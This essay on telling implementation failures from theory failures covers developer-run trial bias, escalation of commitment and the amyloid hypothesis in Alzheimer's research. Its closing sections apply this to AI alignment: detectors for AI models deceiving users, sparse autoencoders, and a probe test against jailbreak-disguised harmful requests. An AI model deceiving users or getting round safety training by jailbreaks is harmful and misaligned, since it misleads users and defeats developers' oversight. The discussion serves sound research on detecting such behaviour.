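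The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of successfully defending a theory by blaming another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was departing from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams, who later corrected Laplace, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier each blamed the assumption that there were no further planets. As Gillies recounts, they worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 observers found it less than one degree from the predicted position. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who explained each failed prediction only after the event.

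No Lean Season is a less clear example. If poor loan delivery had been the only problem in 2017, fixing it should have brought the effect on migration back to roughly its 2014 level. Loan numbers recovered in 2018, but the effect stayed far below that level. Mitchell and colleagues' newer explanation, that busy loan officers favored families who would have migrated anyway, passes Lakatos's test only if it predicts something new. It might predict, for example, that the effect will grow if someone else chooses the families.

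Bayes' theorem shows the importance of Lakatos's requirement that rivals should not predict the same thing. In the worked case, belief in the theory is 0.34 after one failure. Supporters then repair the delivery, confirm that it is good, and predict success, which has a probability of 0.8 if they are right and perhaps 0.05 if the program is useless. If the study shows success, belief rises to 0.89. If they instead predict better outcomes at well-run sites than at badly run ones, that also has a probability of 0.8 if they are right, but perhaps 0.6 if the program is useless, because schools that run programs well tend to do better anyway. If this prediction comes true, belief rises only to 0.41.

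Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, objected that the test has no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can make a comeback. But if he sets a limit, his argument against rejecting a theory at its first failure is also an argument for waiting a little longer once the limit is reached.

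I think that Feyerabend is right about theories.

Repeated failed repairs don't prove that the next one will fail, and Duhem had already conceded that logic doesn't determine when to give up. This objection matters less for funders, who have to set limits anyway because they could spend their money elsewhere, and who can stop funding a program without declaring its theory false.

A funder can use this test to judge whether a string of repairs has earned any confidence. Managers who named a fault and correctly predicted what fixing it would change have a better claim to another grant than managers who explained each failure afterward. Before paying for a repair, the funder can also ask managers to predict a result that would be surprising if the program did not work.

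The test cannot determine how many repairs to fund, and it is of little use after a single trial, when there is no series to judge. A series can also pass by producing new knowledge, which may not be what the funder was paying for. The loan program's researchers could keep correctly predicting new facts about how loan officers behave while families still missed meals before the harvest.

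## Can those who run a program be trusted to say why it failed?

The people who run a program usually know more than anyone else about how it went, but a funder should not accept their explanation of a failure unless others can check it. Each group involved gains from a different explanation. Blaming poor delivery protects the designer's idea and helps the designer argue for another grant. Blaming an unrealistic design or too small a budget protects the staff. Blaming the theory helps researchers with a competing idea, who may then get the funding.

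An explanation can suit the person who gives it and still be true. Evidence Action blamed delivery for No Lean Season's poor result in 2017, and many households had never received the loans they accepted. An explanation that harms the person giving it is stronger evidence. A designer who says that staff did everything right and the idea failed anyway has little reason to make this up, and neither does a site manager who admits to skipping half the sessions.

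### Trials run by developers

Most of the evidence on these interests comes from comparing trials run by a program's developers with trials run by independent researchers. By 2005, criminologists had examined evaluators' influence over programs in 12 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In 11 of them, effects were larger when evaluators had such influence. Another analysis, of 300 randomized trials of programs to reduce offending, also found substantially larger effects when the evaluator had a lot of influence over the program.

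*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same education program, because developers might have been testing better programs. Effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had conducted or paid for the study.

Criminologists have proposed two explanations for why programs get better results in trials run by their developers. The "high-fidelity" view is that developers make sure staff deliver the program correctly, and the "cynical" view is that developers bias the study in their program's favor. The two views lead to different diagnoses when a program succeeds in its developer's trial but fails in an independent one. If the high-fidelity view is right, the independent trial probably suffered an implementation failure. If the cynical view is right, bias inflated the first result, and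 the independent trial is the better evidence about the theory.

The size of the gap does not show whether lower fidelity caused it. The University of Cambridge's *Poor fidelity may mean effective education strategies never see light of day* describes simulated trials in which every 5% loss of fidelity cut a program's effect by 5%. At that rate, fidelity in the independent studies would have to be about 59% of the developers' level (1 ÷ 1.7) to explain the whole gap. That shortfall is large but possible. Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention programs and concluded that well-implemented programs had effects two to three times as large as poorly implemented ones.

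Better delivery cannot explain everything, though. Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for an independent study expects a report whatever the result, while a developer who commissions a study can decide not to release it.

### The dispute over bias

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner argued that the cynical view deserved serious testing. He pointed to four prevention programs that had done well in their developers' trials and badly in independent ones. One of them, Reconnecting Youth, a group program for teenagers at high risk of drug use, does not fit the high-fidelity view. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behavior, and that the harm grew as fidelity improved. The developers' study had not assigned participants at random, and far more people refused to join the program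 group than the comparison group. This weak design could have produced the developers' good results without any dishonesty.

Project ALERT, a school course on drugs, fits the high-fidelity view better. The course reduced smoking and marijuana use in its developers' trials, but an independent trial with different instructors found no effect. The independent evaluators later reported that the course worked in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This finding gives some support to a diagnosis of implementation failure, and it came from people with no stake in the program. But they found the pattern after the overall result was known, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

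Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that Eisner looked for bias in only one direction. Independent evaluators may want a developer's "scalp", or expect a negative finding to attract more attention. Developers may also choose sites that they can tell will deliver the program well, in which case their involvement doesn't explain the good delivery.

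Their counterexample was their own work on restorative justice conferences, which typically bring offenders together with their victims. They had designed or directed 12 randomized trials. The average effect on reconvictions was zero in the four Canberra trials that they analyzed themselves, while reconvictions fell by 0.19 standard deviations in the eight that independent researchers analyzed.

Two things weaken the comparison. Changes of police leadership had disrupted delivery in Canberra, while the other sites were more stable. Sherman and Strang had also described themselves as independent evaluators at the time, even though they trained the police and reminded officers to refer cases. If the Canberra trials count as independent, they are no longer a counterexample. Sherman and Strang had difficulty classifying their own role, and the problem extends to the whole literature because published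 reports rarely describe such roles in enough detail for anyone else to classify them.

The pattern is common but not universal. A 2012 analysis of 42 evaluations of policing programs found no link between the evaluator's involvement and the size of the effect. Deliberate fraud is probably a small part of the bias that does occur. *Bias in Intervention Research*, a report of a meeting at NICHD, the US child health institute, describes the sources of bias as mostly subtle and unwitting, and dishonesty as very rare.

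All these studies compare effect sizes. They do not measure how often developers misdiagnose a failure, which would be harder because someone would have to know the right diagnosis. Still, a developer who can unwittingly make a program look more effective can probably also overestimate how much poor delivery contributed to a failure.

### Escalating commitment

Managers may also defend a failing program because they chose it. The best-known test of this tendency is Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Undergraduates played an executive at a struggling company and put $10 million of research money into one of its two divisions. They then saw invented results for the next five years. Some learned that their division had recovered while the other declined further, and others learned the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two. A separate group made only the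 second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves gave their original division 64.8% of the new money after bad results and 46.0% after good results. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice. The usual explanation is that people try to justify their earlier decision. Blaming poor execution is convenient for a manager in this position because it makes further spending look sensible.

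Later experimenters have had trouble reproducing the result. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the subject to advertising or product design. In seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom had made the first choice, the students on average put 54.1% of the money back into their original division after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, returned to Staw's original story, also with 365 participants. People gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The 2021 study left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down a reason for their first choice, which might matter if escalation comes from a wish to justify oneself.

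Other results are more favorable to Staw's findings. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for them. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss.

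Responsibility may matter mainly because people tend to be responsible for things they already favor. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), people who preferred the chosen option but had not made the original decision reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers took preference into account, responsibility had no further effect. If so, replacing a program's director with an equally enthusiastic deputy would change little.

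None of these experiments shows that continuing is a mistake. Staw's students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, and a struggling division may need it more. Persisting can also benefit the decision-maker. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports experiments with a total of 3,888 people, in which observers saw decision-makers who escalated as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A manager who gives up on a bad program may therefore lose some of the funder's trust even while saving the funder money.

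### What outsiders miss

People who run a program know things about its delivery that rarely appear in an evaluator's data. During a Memphis trial of the Nurse–Family Partnership, a US home-visiting program, half the nurses quit to take better-paid jobs. Someone who saw only a count of visits might not realize that many families had lost a nurse they knew.

Insiders may also know where to look for harm. In Canberra, Sherman and Strang had theoretical reasons to expect Aboriginal offenders to respond differently to restorative justice conferences, so they examined those offenders' results separately. Arrests of Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 300% in the conference group, but not among those who went to court. None of the independent evaluators elsewhere reported checking for differences by race.

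Outsiders can also reject a sound idea after one poor test. Independent evaluators of a police patrol experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s concluded that extra patrols had no effect on crime. The study covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to show that patrols don't work. According to Sherman and Strang, robbery had changed substantially in the expected direction, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. They add that the conclusion misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial at 110 high-crime locations found the opposite. Sherman helped run that trial, so he is not neutral, and it tested patrols concentrated at a few places rather than spread over whole areas.

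The developers of the Nurse–Family Partnership have argued that an independent trial can come too early, before a program has reached the form its designers want to defend. This is reasonable for a program in its first years, but developers can always say that their program is not ready yet. These developers reduced this risk by letting others decide when an independent US trial was due. They also recommended that other countries run an independent randomized trial before investing on a large scale.

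### Making a diagnosis credible

Designers and outsiders can each do the part of the diagnosis they are better placed to do. Before a trial begins, the designers should say what counts as adequate delivery, because they know which parts of the program matter. For a tutoring program, they might require 80% of pupils to attend at least 20 sessions, with tutors following the lesson plan in most of them. Once the results are in, the designers cannot raise the standard to 30 sessions and call the trial a failure of implementation.

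People who do not work for the program should then collect the attendance figures and observe the lessons, preferably before anyone knows the test scores. A small charity may not be able to afford observers at every site, but unannounced visits to a random sample would cost much less and be hard for staff to prepare for.

Whoever offers a diagnosis should also name an observation that would count against it. Otherwise, managers can blame delivery after every failure.

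| Diagnosis | Who tends to gain from it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff delivered the program badly | Designers | Sites that met the agreed standard did no better than their own control groups |
| The budget was too small | Staff | Sites that received extra money delivered the program no better |
| The theory was wrong | Rivals | The program helped at sites where outsiders had confirmed good delivery |
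| The study missed a real effect | Designers and staff | The confidence interval was too narrow to include a worthwhile benefit |

Evaluators need to fix the outcome measure in advance as well. In the British restorative justice trials, Sherman and Strang ran the program and Joanna Shapland evaluated it independently. Shapland's draft report measured how many offenders were reconvicted. After reading it, Sherman suggested adding the number of reconvictions, which turned out to be 27% lower across the seven trials. He may well have been right that this is the better measure, but agreeing on it beforehand would have removed any doubt about whether he would have suggested it if the result had been unfavorable.

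Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Preregistration does little if nobody compares the plan with the final report. Foster, in *Intervening Early*, a set of slides on evaluation, proposes that funders stop paying researchers who do not report the analyses they originally planned. Holder (2009) argues that having the same team design and evaluate a program matters less if other researchers can reanalyze the data.

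Changing who decides on further funding may help too. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right about preferences, the new decision-maker should also be someone who did not already favor the program. Holding managers accountable for how they decide has weaker support. The 1992 article *Deescalation strategies* reported evidence for it, but a 2021 replication did not confirm the original effects.

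Many programs fail before anyone has agreed on a standard for delivery or sent an observer to check it. The best evidence about delivery is then usually whatever staff recorded before they knew the outcome. For example, an attendance register from October is better evidence than an interview the following June with a manager who has already seen the test scores.

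## Does the distinction hold for research programs?

The distinction holds for research programs, but these programs usually rest on several theories, and a result can refute one while leaving the others untested. Anyone who calls a disappointing result a theory failure therefore has to say which theory failed. Good implementation and success also mean different things in research than in a service such as tutoring.

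### Fidelity when the plan should change

Fidelity to the proposal is a poor standard for judging how well a research program was implemented. Pupils whose school skips half the lessons in a reading program have not received the program, but a laboratory that drops half its planned experiments may have learned from the first few that the rest were pointless. Funders pay researchers to find out things that nobody knew when the plan was written, so a team that still follows its original proposal three years later may not be learning much.

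In *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, Unwin, Challis and colleagues (2026) defend small, intensive studies of how a treatment acts on the body. They say a defining feature of these studies is that researchers can revise the hypothesis as results come in, but they admit that patterns picked out after seeing the data often fail to reappear. They want researchers to fix the outcome measures in advance, and acknowledge that this conflicts with flexibility.

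The conflict is smaller if fidelity applies to each experiment rather than to the whole program. A team can change what it does next as often as the evidence warrants. Once an experiment has started, the team should keep to the rules it set for who takes part, what dose they get and what result would count as success. A funder can then ask whether the work was good enough to answer the question rather than whether it matched the proposal.

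Freedom to change the plan can also hide a failure. A team with a grant to slow dementia might find that too hard and switch to measuring brain proteins more precisely. Even very good measurements would not be evidence that the original idea was sound. If the team records each change and the reason for it at the time, the funder can at least see when the question changed.

An experiment that clearly shows a drug does not work may have done what the funder paid for, whereas a tutoring program with no effect has failed its pupils. An experiment fails as research when it leaves everyone as uncertain as before. Unwin and colleagues estimate that a $5 million study that prevents a $200 million trial from failing could repay its cost forty times over, assuming the small study gives the right answer and the company acts on it.

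### Four layers of theory

A research program typically depends on four claims:

1. The problem matters in the way the researchers suppose.
2. Solving a particular technical question would help with the problem.
3. A particular method can solve that question.
4. The team carried out the method competently and with enough resources.

The first three are theories, and the fourth concerns implementation. The second resembles the conceptual theory of a social program, and the third resembles its action theory.

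Suppose a chemist invents a drug to dissolve a harmful protein in the brain, and a competent trial shows that it dissolves none. This is a theory failure for the chemist, whose theory was that the compound would work. It is only an implementation failure for a neurologist who believes the protein causes dementia, because nobody has removed the protein yet. Both are right because they are judging different theories.

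The same defense can work for a more basic claim. If another drug does remove the protein and patients get no better, that result counts against the neurologist's belief that removal helps them. But a geneticist who claims only that the protein starts the disease can say that patients got the drug too late.

The broader a claim is, the easier it is to defend, because its supporters can blame every failure on something narrower. The history of Alzheimer's research shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a defense is an excuse or a correct diagnosis.

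### The amyloid hypothesis

Two enzymes in the brain, β-secretase and γ-secretase, cut a fragment called amyloid-β from a larger protein, APP. In people with Alzheimer's disease, these fragments clump into plaques between neurons, while another protein, tau, forms tangles inside the neurons. The amyloid hypothesis is that amyloid-β build-up sets off the disease, and that later steps, including the tau tangles, lead to neuron death and dementia.

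*If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease, why have anti-amyloid therapies not yet slowed...* (Haass and Selkoe, 2022) reviews the evidence that amyloid drives the disease, most of which is genetic. People with Down syndrome have a third copy of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, and they develop signs of Alzheimer's from their 40s or earlier. In rare cases, people have an extra copy of only part of that chromosome. They develop the disease if that part includes the APP gene, but not otherwise. Inherited early-onset Alzheimer's comes from mutations in three genes, one for APP and two for part of γ-secretase. All of these mutations make amyloid-β more plentiful or more likely to clump. A mutation found in Iceland cuts amyloid-β production by about 40% for life and protects carriers against Alzheimer's.

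This strongly supports the first layer, at least in the inherited forms. It gives much weaker support to the second, that removing amyloid from someone who already has symptoms will help. The Icelanders had less amyloid-β from birth. In inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid starts to collect more than 20 years before thinking declines, and by the time symptoms appear, the later steps of the disease may continue without it.

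### The drugs that failed

Companies tried many ways to lower amyloid before any slowed Alzheimer's disease. Haass and Selkoe give a reason why each of the failed trials was not a fair test.

| Drug | Intended action | Haass and Selkoe's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AN1792 | Vaccine against amyloid-β | Brain inflammation stopped the trial after one or two doses |
| R-flurbiprofen | Alter γ-secretase | Very little of it entered the brain |
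| Tramiprosate and scyllo-inositol | Interfere with how amyloid-β binds or clumps | No evidence that they lowered amyloid |
| Semagacestat | Block γ-secretase | Severe side effects at doses close to the useful ones |
| Bapineuzumab | Antibody against amyloid-β | Brain swelling forced doctors to use very low doses |
| Solanezumab | Antibody against single molecules of amyloid-β | About a quarter of patients did not have Alzheimer's, and nobody documented a fall in plaques |
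| Five β-secretase inhibitors | Block β-secretase | Side effects stopped most of the trials |

All these explanations place the failure in the third or fourth layer, not in the first two. Several are convincing, since a trial of a drug that barely enters the brain cannot show what removing amyloid would do. But both authors have worked on amyloid since the early 1990s, and they wrote the list after the trials had failed.

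Some of the evidence also fits the list badly. According to *Intracellular amyloid hypothesis for ultra‐early phase pathology of Alzheimer's disease* (2021), an amyloid-β vaccine had cleared amyloid from the brains of the patients who were examined, yet their medical records showed no improvement. If so, stopping the injections early does not fully explain the vaccine's failure. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2014) notes that γ-secretase inhibitors made patients' thinking worse. That result is discouraging, though it may be a side effect, because γ-secretase also acts on other proteins.

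Also in 2014, *Perspectives on future Alzheimer therapies* suggested other explanations for the same failures. Some patients might have had another illness, the tests might have been too crude, the doses too low, or the treatment too late. The drugs might also have attacked the wrong form of amyloid, since the density of plaques does not match the severity of dementia. The article proposed a new antibody, BAN2401, against soluble amyloid clusters called protofibrils. Other scientists proposed that amyloid does its harm inside the neuron, a version of the hypothesis that the antibodies could not have tested.

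By Lakatos's test, a defense earns credit if it leads to a new prediction that comes true. The protofibril defense at least came with a drug that could fail. But nobody had a clear duty to find the root cause of the failed Alzheimer's trials and settle which explanation was right. *Unraveling the Gordian knot* (2021) contrasts this with major transport accidents, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Outsiders also could not count on seeing the full trial data.

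### Did the drug reach its target?

Drug developers treat a negative trial as a test of the hypothesis only if the drug reached its target and affected it, which they call target engagement. In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012) examined 44 programs at Pfizer that had reached a decision in Phase II, usually the first stage at which a company looks for a benefit in patients. Most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy. In 43% of cases, they could not conclude whether the company had adequately tested the drug's mechanism.

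Morgan and colleagues recommend checking the "three pillars of survival": whether enough of the drug reaches the place where it is meant to act, whether it binds to its target there, and whether the binding changes what the target does. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) reports that only 32% of the Pfizer programs had positive results, and that those programs had generally tested the mechanism in people. This does not prove the checks caused the success, because a company may study a drug more closely when it already looks promising.

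Antipsychotic drugs illustrate what the rule requires. Unwin and colleagues' table of landmark studies includes brain scans of fewer than 15 people, which showed that these drugs work when they occupy 60 to 80% of one type of dopamine receptor. If a new antipsychotic occupied only 30% and failed, the trial would be poor evidence against blocking that receptor. The early Alzheimer's trials had no such benchmark, and most did not include scans to measure amyloid in patients' brains.

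A hypothetical example shows how much a scan can matter. Suppose a neurologist gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that removing amyloid helps patients and 0.2 to the claim that a new drug will remove enough of it, and treats the two claims as independent. If both are true, the trial shows a benefit with probability 0.8. If either is false, it never does.

| Result of the trial | Belief that removing amyloid helps |
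|---|---|
| No benefit, and nobody measured amyloid | 0.66 |
| No benefit, and scans show that the amyloid is still there | 0.70 |
| No benefit, and scans show that enough amyloid has gone | 0.32 |

In the first case, belief that the drug removes enough amyloid and so helps patients falls from 0.14 to 0.03, while the broader belief that removing amyloid helps hardly changes. The same trial can therefore be decisive for the drug's inventor and a minor setback for everyone else. But eight such failures by unrelated drugs would together lower the broader belief to 0.37.

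Ignoring the rule can waste a long trial. The A4 study was meant to test whether earlier treatment would work. It gave solanezumab or a placebo for four and a half years to people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and the result was negative. But solanezumab does not clear plaques, so as *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (2026) points out, the failure could be due to the timing or the choice of drug.

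### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two newer antibodies do clear plaques. Lecanemab, originally called BAN2401, comes from the Japanese company Eisai, and donanemab comes from the US company Eli Lilly. *Amyloid immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* (2025) reports that over 18 months, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% and donanemab by 35% compared with a placebo. The donanemab figure is for people with low or medium levels of tau. HMP Global Learning Network reports that among all participants, donanemab slowed decline by 22.3% on the same scale and by 28.9% on the CDR-SB, an 18-point rating of memory, thinking and daily life.

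The table compares these drugs with three other antibodies. Its amyloid figures for aducanumab and lecanemab come from *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (2026). These figures are in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia.

| Antibody | Amyloid removed | Slowing of decline on the CDR-SB |
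|---|---|---|
| Solanezumab | No documented fall in plaques | No clear benefit |
| Gantenerumab, two trials | Substantial | No clear benefit |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE trial | 54 centiloids | None |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE trial | 64 centiloids | 22% |
| Lecanemab | 59 centiloids | 27% |
| Donanemab | 87 centiloids | 29% |

These results support the second layer, since the drugs that clearly slowed decline all removed a lot of amyloid. They give less support to the idea that earlier drugs targeted the wrong form of amyloid, because donanemab targets plaques rather than protofibrils and works about as well as lecanemab, which also clears plaques.

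John Hardy, who helped propose the amyloid hypothesis, goes further, saying that successful therapies remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not (comments collected by Andrews in *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review*). Gantenerumab is an exception. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reports that it reduced plaques but did not help patients. In 2022, Haass and Selkoe had named it, alongside lecanemab and donanemab, as a drug whose better-run trials might soon provide convincing evidence.

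Supporters can reply that gantenerumab, and aducanumab in the ENGAGE trial, removed too little amyloid from too few people. By the end of ENGAGE, 31% of patients on the high dose had scans negative for amyloid, compared with 48% in EMERGE. Pang, Brothers and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies*, found that patients whose amyloid had cleared declined less than other patients on the drug. Most of the team works for Biogen, which made aducanumab. Nobody assigned clearance at random, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing well-run schools with badly run ones. Patients who started with less amyloid would reach a negative scan more easily and might have declined more slowly anyway.

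### Is the benefit large enough?

Even if removing amyloid slows the disease, it may not slow it enough to matter. *Re-evaluation of the efficacy and safety of anti-Aβ monoclonal antibodies*, a 2025 analysis, pooled three trials of the two drugs and found an average difference of 0.49 points on the 18-point CDR-SB. Haass and Selkoe concede that the field has no widely validated standard for how large a difference patients and families would notice.

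In April 2026, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies with 20,342 participants and found average effects of only 0.11 standard deviations on thinking and 0.12 on the severity of dementia, which they called trivial. According to Cochrane's summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody developed brain swelling, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on a placebo. Most of those people had no symptoms from it, but the swelling can reveal who is getting the drug, which could bias ratings in its favor. Nonino and colleagues concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful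 benefits, and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026) soon objected, in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, that the review had pooled antibodies that clear amyloid with others that do not. Only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. In a published response to another *Letter to the editor*, Nonino and colleagues wrote that they had also analyzed each drug separately and that some of the older antibodies had removed amyloid too.

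Hardy and Selkoe both signed the critique, and Hardy has consulted for Eisai and Lilly. The review declared no commercial conflicts. But the disagreement is partly about which question the review addressed. If the question is whether antibodies against amyloid have been worth pursuing as a class, pooling them all is reasonable. If it is whether removing amyloid helps, trials of drugs that left it in place should not count. The critics are right that the pooled average cannot support the review's conclusion about removal. However, leaving out the older drugs raises the estimated effect only to about half a point.

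Health services have mostly been unimpressed by the drugs. NICE, which decides what England's health service should pay for, had rejected both. In July, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (Marshall, 2026) reported that talks with the companies were continuing. In October, Spain upheld its refusal to fund them, according to *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (Redacción Médica, 2026). A health service can refuse to fund the drugs without rejecting the amyloid hypothesis, because it also has to consider cost and side effects.

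It is still unclear whether treatment starts too late. *Efficacy and safety of passive immunotherapies targeting amyloid beta in Alzheimer's disease* (2025) found better results in trials of people at an early stage of the disease, but those trials also tended to use the newer antibodies. Long-term follow-up is hard to interpret because everyone in the lecanemab trial could take the drug after 18 months, which ended the placebo comparison (*Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, 2026). In a better test now under way, Lilly is giving donanemab or a placebo to about 3,000 people before they have symptoms, with the main results due after November 2027 (registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*). Because donanemab clears plaques, a negative result would be much harder to explain away than the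 one in the A4 study.

A rival approach has produced a promising early result. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports on a Phase II trial of diranersen, which targets tau. After 96 weeks, people on the most effective dose had declined 38% less than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. Phase II results often shrink in larger trials, especially when they come from the best of several doses. If larger trials confirm this one, it would be a reason to spend the next grant on tau. It would not refute the first layer, though, since tau tangles are one of the steps that amyloid is supposed to set off.

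As of December 2026, the first layer has strong support in inherited Alzheimer's and reasonable support in the common form. Removing amyloid after symptoms appear probably slows decline a little, and experts disagree about whether patients benefit enough. The third layer was false for many early drugs and is true for at least two later ones. So people who said in 2014 that the failures did not refute the hypothesis were right, but patients have gained much less than its supporters hoped.

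### Questions for an alignment agenda

An alignment agenda depends on the same four layers. Imagine a team that wants to build a lie detector for AI models, which would read a model's internal activity and flag deceptive answers. If the detector disappoints, these questions help to find out why:

1. Does the problem matter as supposed? Is deliberate deception by AI models a serious danger, or do honest mistakes cause most of the harm?
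2. Would solving the technical question help? If developers had a perfect lie detector, could they use it to prevent the harm, and would they?
3. Can the method solve the question? Has the detector worked on a model whose lies the researchers already knew about?
4. Did the team do the work well enough? Did it have the data, computing power and time it needed, by a standard it set before seeing the results?
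5. Did the method reach its target? Does the detector respond to deception, or to something that often accompanies it, such as an unusual topic?
6. Could the test have found a useful improvement? Was it large enough, and did the team compare the detector with a cheaper method, such as questioning the model again?
7. What would change supporters' minds? Which result would make them give up the detector, and which would make them give up on detecting lies?

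Starting with questions 4 to 6 usually takes the least work. If the team trained the detector on too few examples, the detector's failure doesn't answer the first three questions. If the team did the work well and the test was sound, the method has failed, but someone who still believes in detecting lies can try another method. Supporters should answer the last question before the results arrive.

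The second question is harder to answer for alignment than for Alzheimer's. Doctors can see within 18 months whether patients are declining more slowly. An alignment agenda may aim to prevent harm from AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers often cannot measure whether solving the technical question would help and have to argue that it would. A method can therefore pass every available test even though no one has tested whether it would prevent that harm.

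## Why did sparse autoencoders disappoint in AI interpretability?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) disappointed because they missed or distorted many of the concepts researchers hoped to find inside AI models. For a long time, the scores used to measure progress hid the problem.

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work on the inside. Anyone who has a model's files can read every number in it, but can't tell from the numbers alone what they represent. If researchers could translate the numbers into concepts that people understand, they might notice that a model was deceiving its users even when its answers looked honest. From 2023, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would do this translation.

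This agenda has the same four layers as other research programs. The first is the claim that developers need to look inside models because behavior alone can mislead them. The second is that a list of the concepts active inside a model would meet that need. The third is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce that list. The fourth is that researchers built and trained their SAEs well enough.

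### How an SAE works

As a language model reads a text, it produces an activation for each word or part of a word, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a single meaning and may be high for several unrelated topics. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, with each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. With only two numbers, a model could represent cats, chairs and bread as three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The arrows aren't at right angles, so the concepts interfere with each other, but this causes little confusion if few texts involve more than one of them.

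Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *x* is the activation, each *f* is the direction of one concept (a "feature"), and each *a* is how strongly that concept is present. "Sparse" means that nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any given word.

An SAE tries to recover this sum. Its first half, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called latents. Its second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation as *x̂*. For a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, or 32 for every number in the activation. Training adjusts the SAE to minimize the average of

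‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the sizes of the latents, so it penalizes the SAE for using many of them, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activation without separating anything. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Early SAEs on small models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

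The formula has no term for concepts, so researchers were betting that the lowest-penalty way to rebuild an activation would use the model's own features. This can be false even if the features exist. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when a text mentions Paris. If all the decoder's directions have length 1, using both correct latents incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of only about 1.4*λ*. Training therefore favors a "Paris" latent that includes part of the "city" direction, and the "city" latent doesn't activate when the text is about Paris. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who monitored the "city" latent would miss texts about Paris, and the SAE's reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

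### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so they chose a task that makes sense without reference to interpretability. The task was to detect requests from users who intend harm, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

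The team compared two kinds of detector. A dense linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labeled examples. An SAE probe does the same with only a few latents. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

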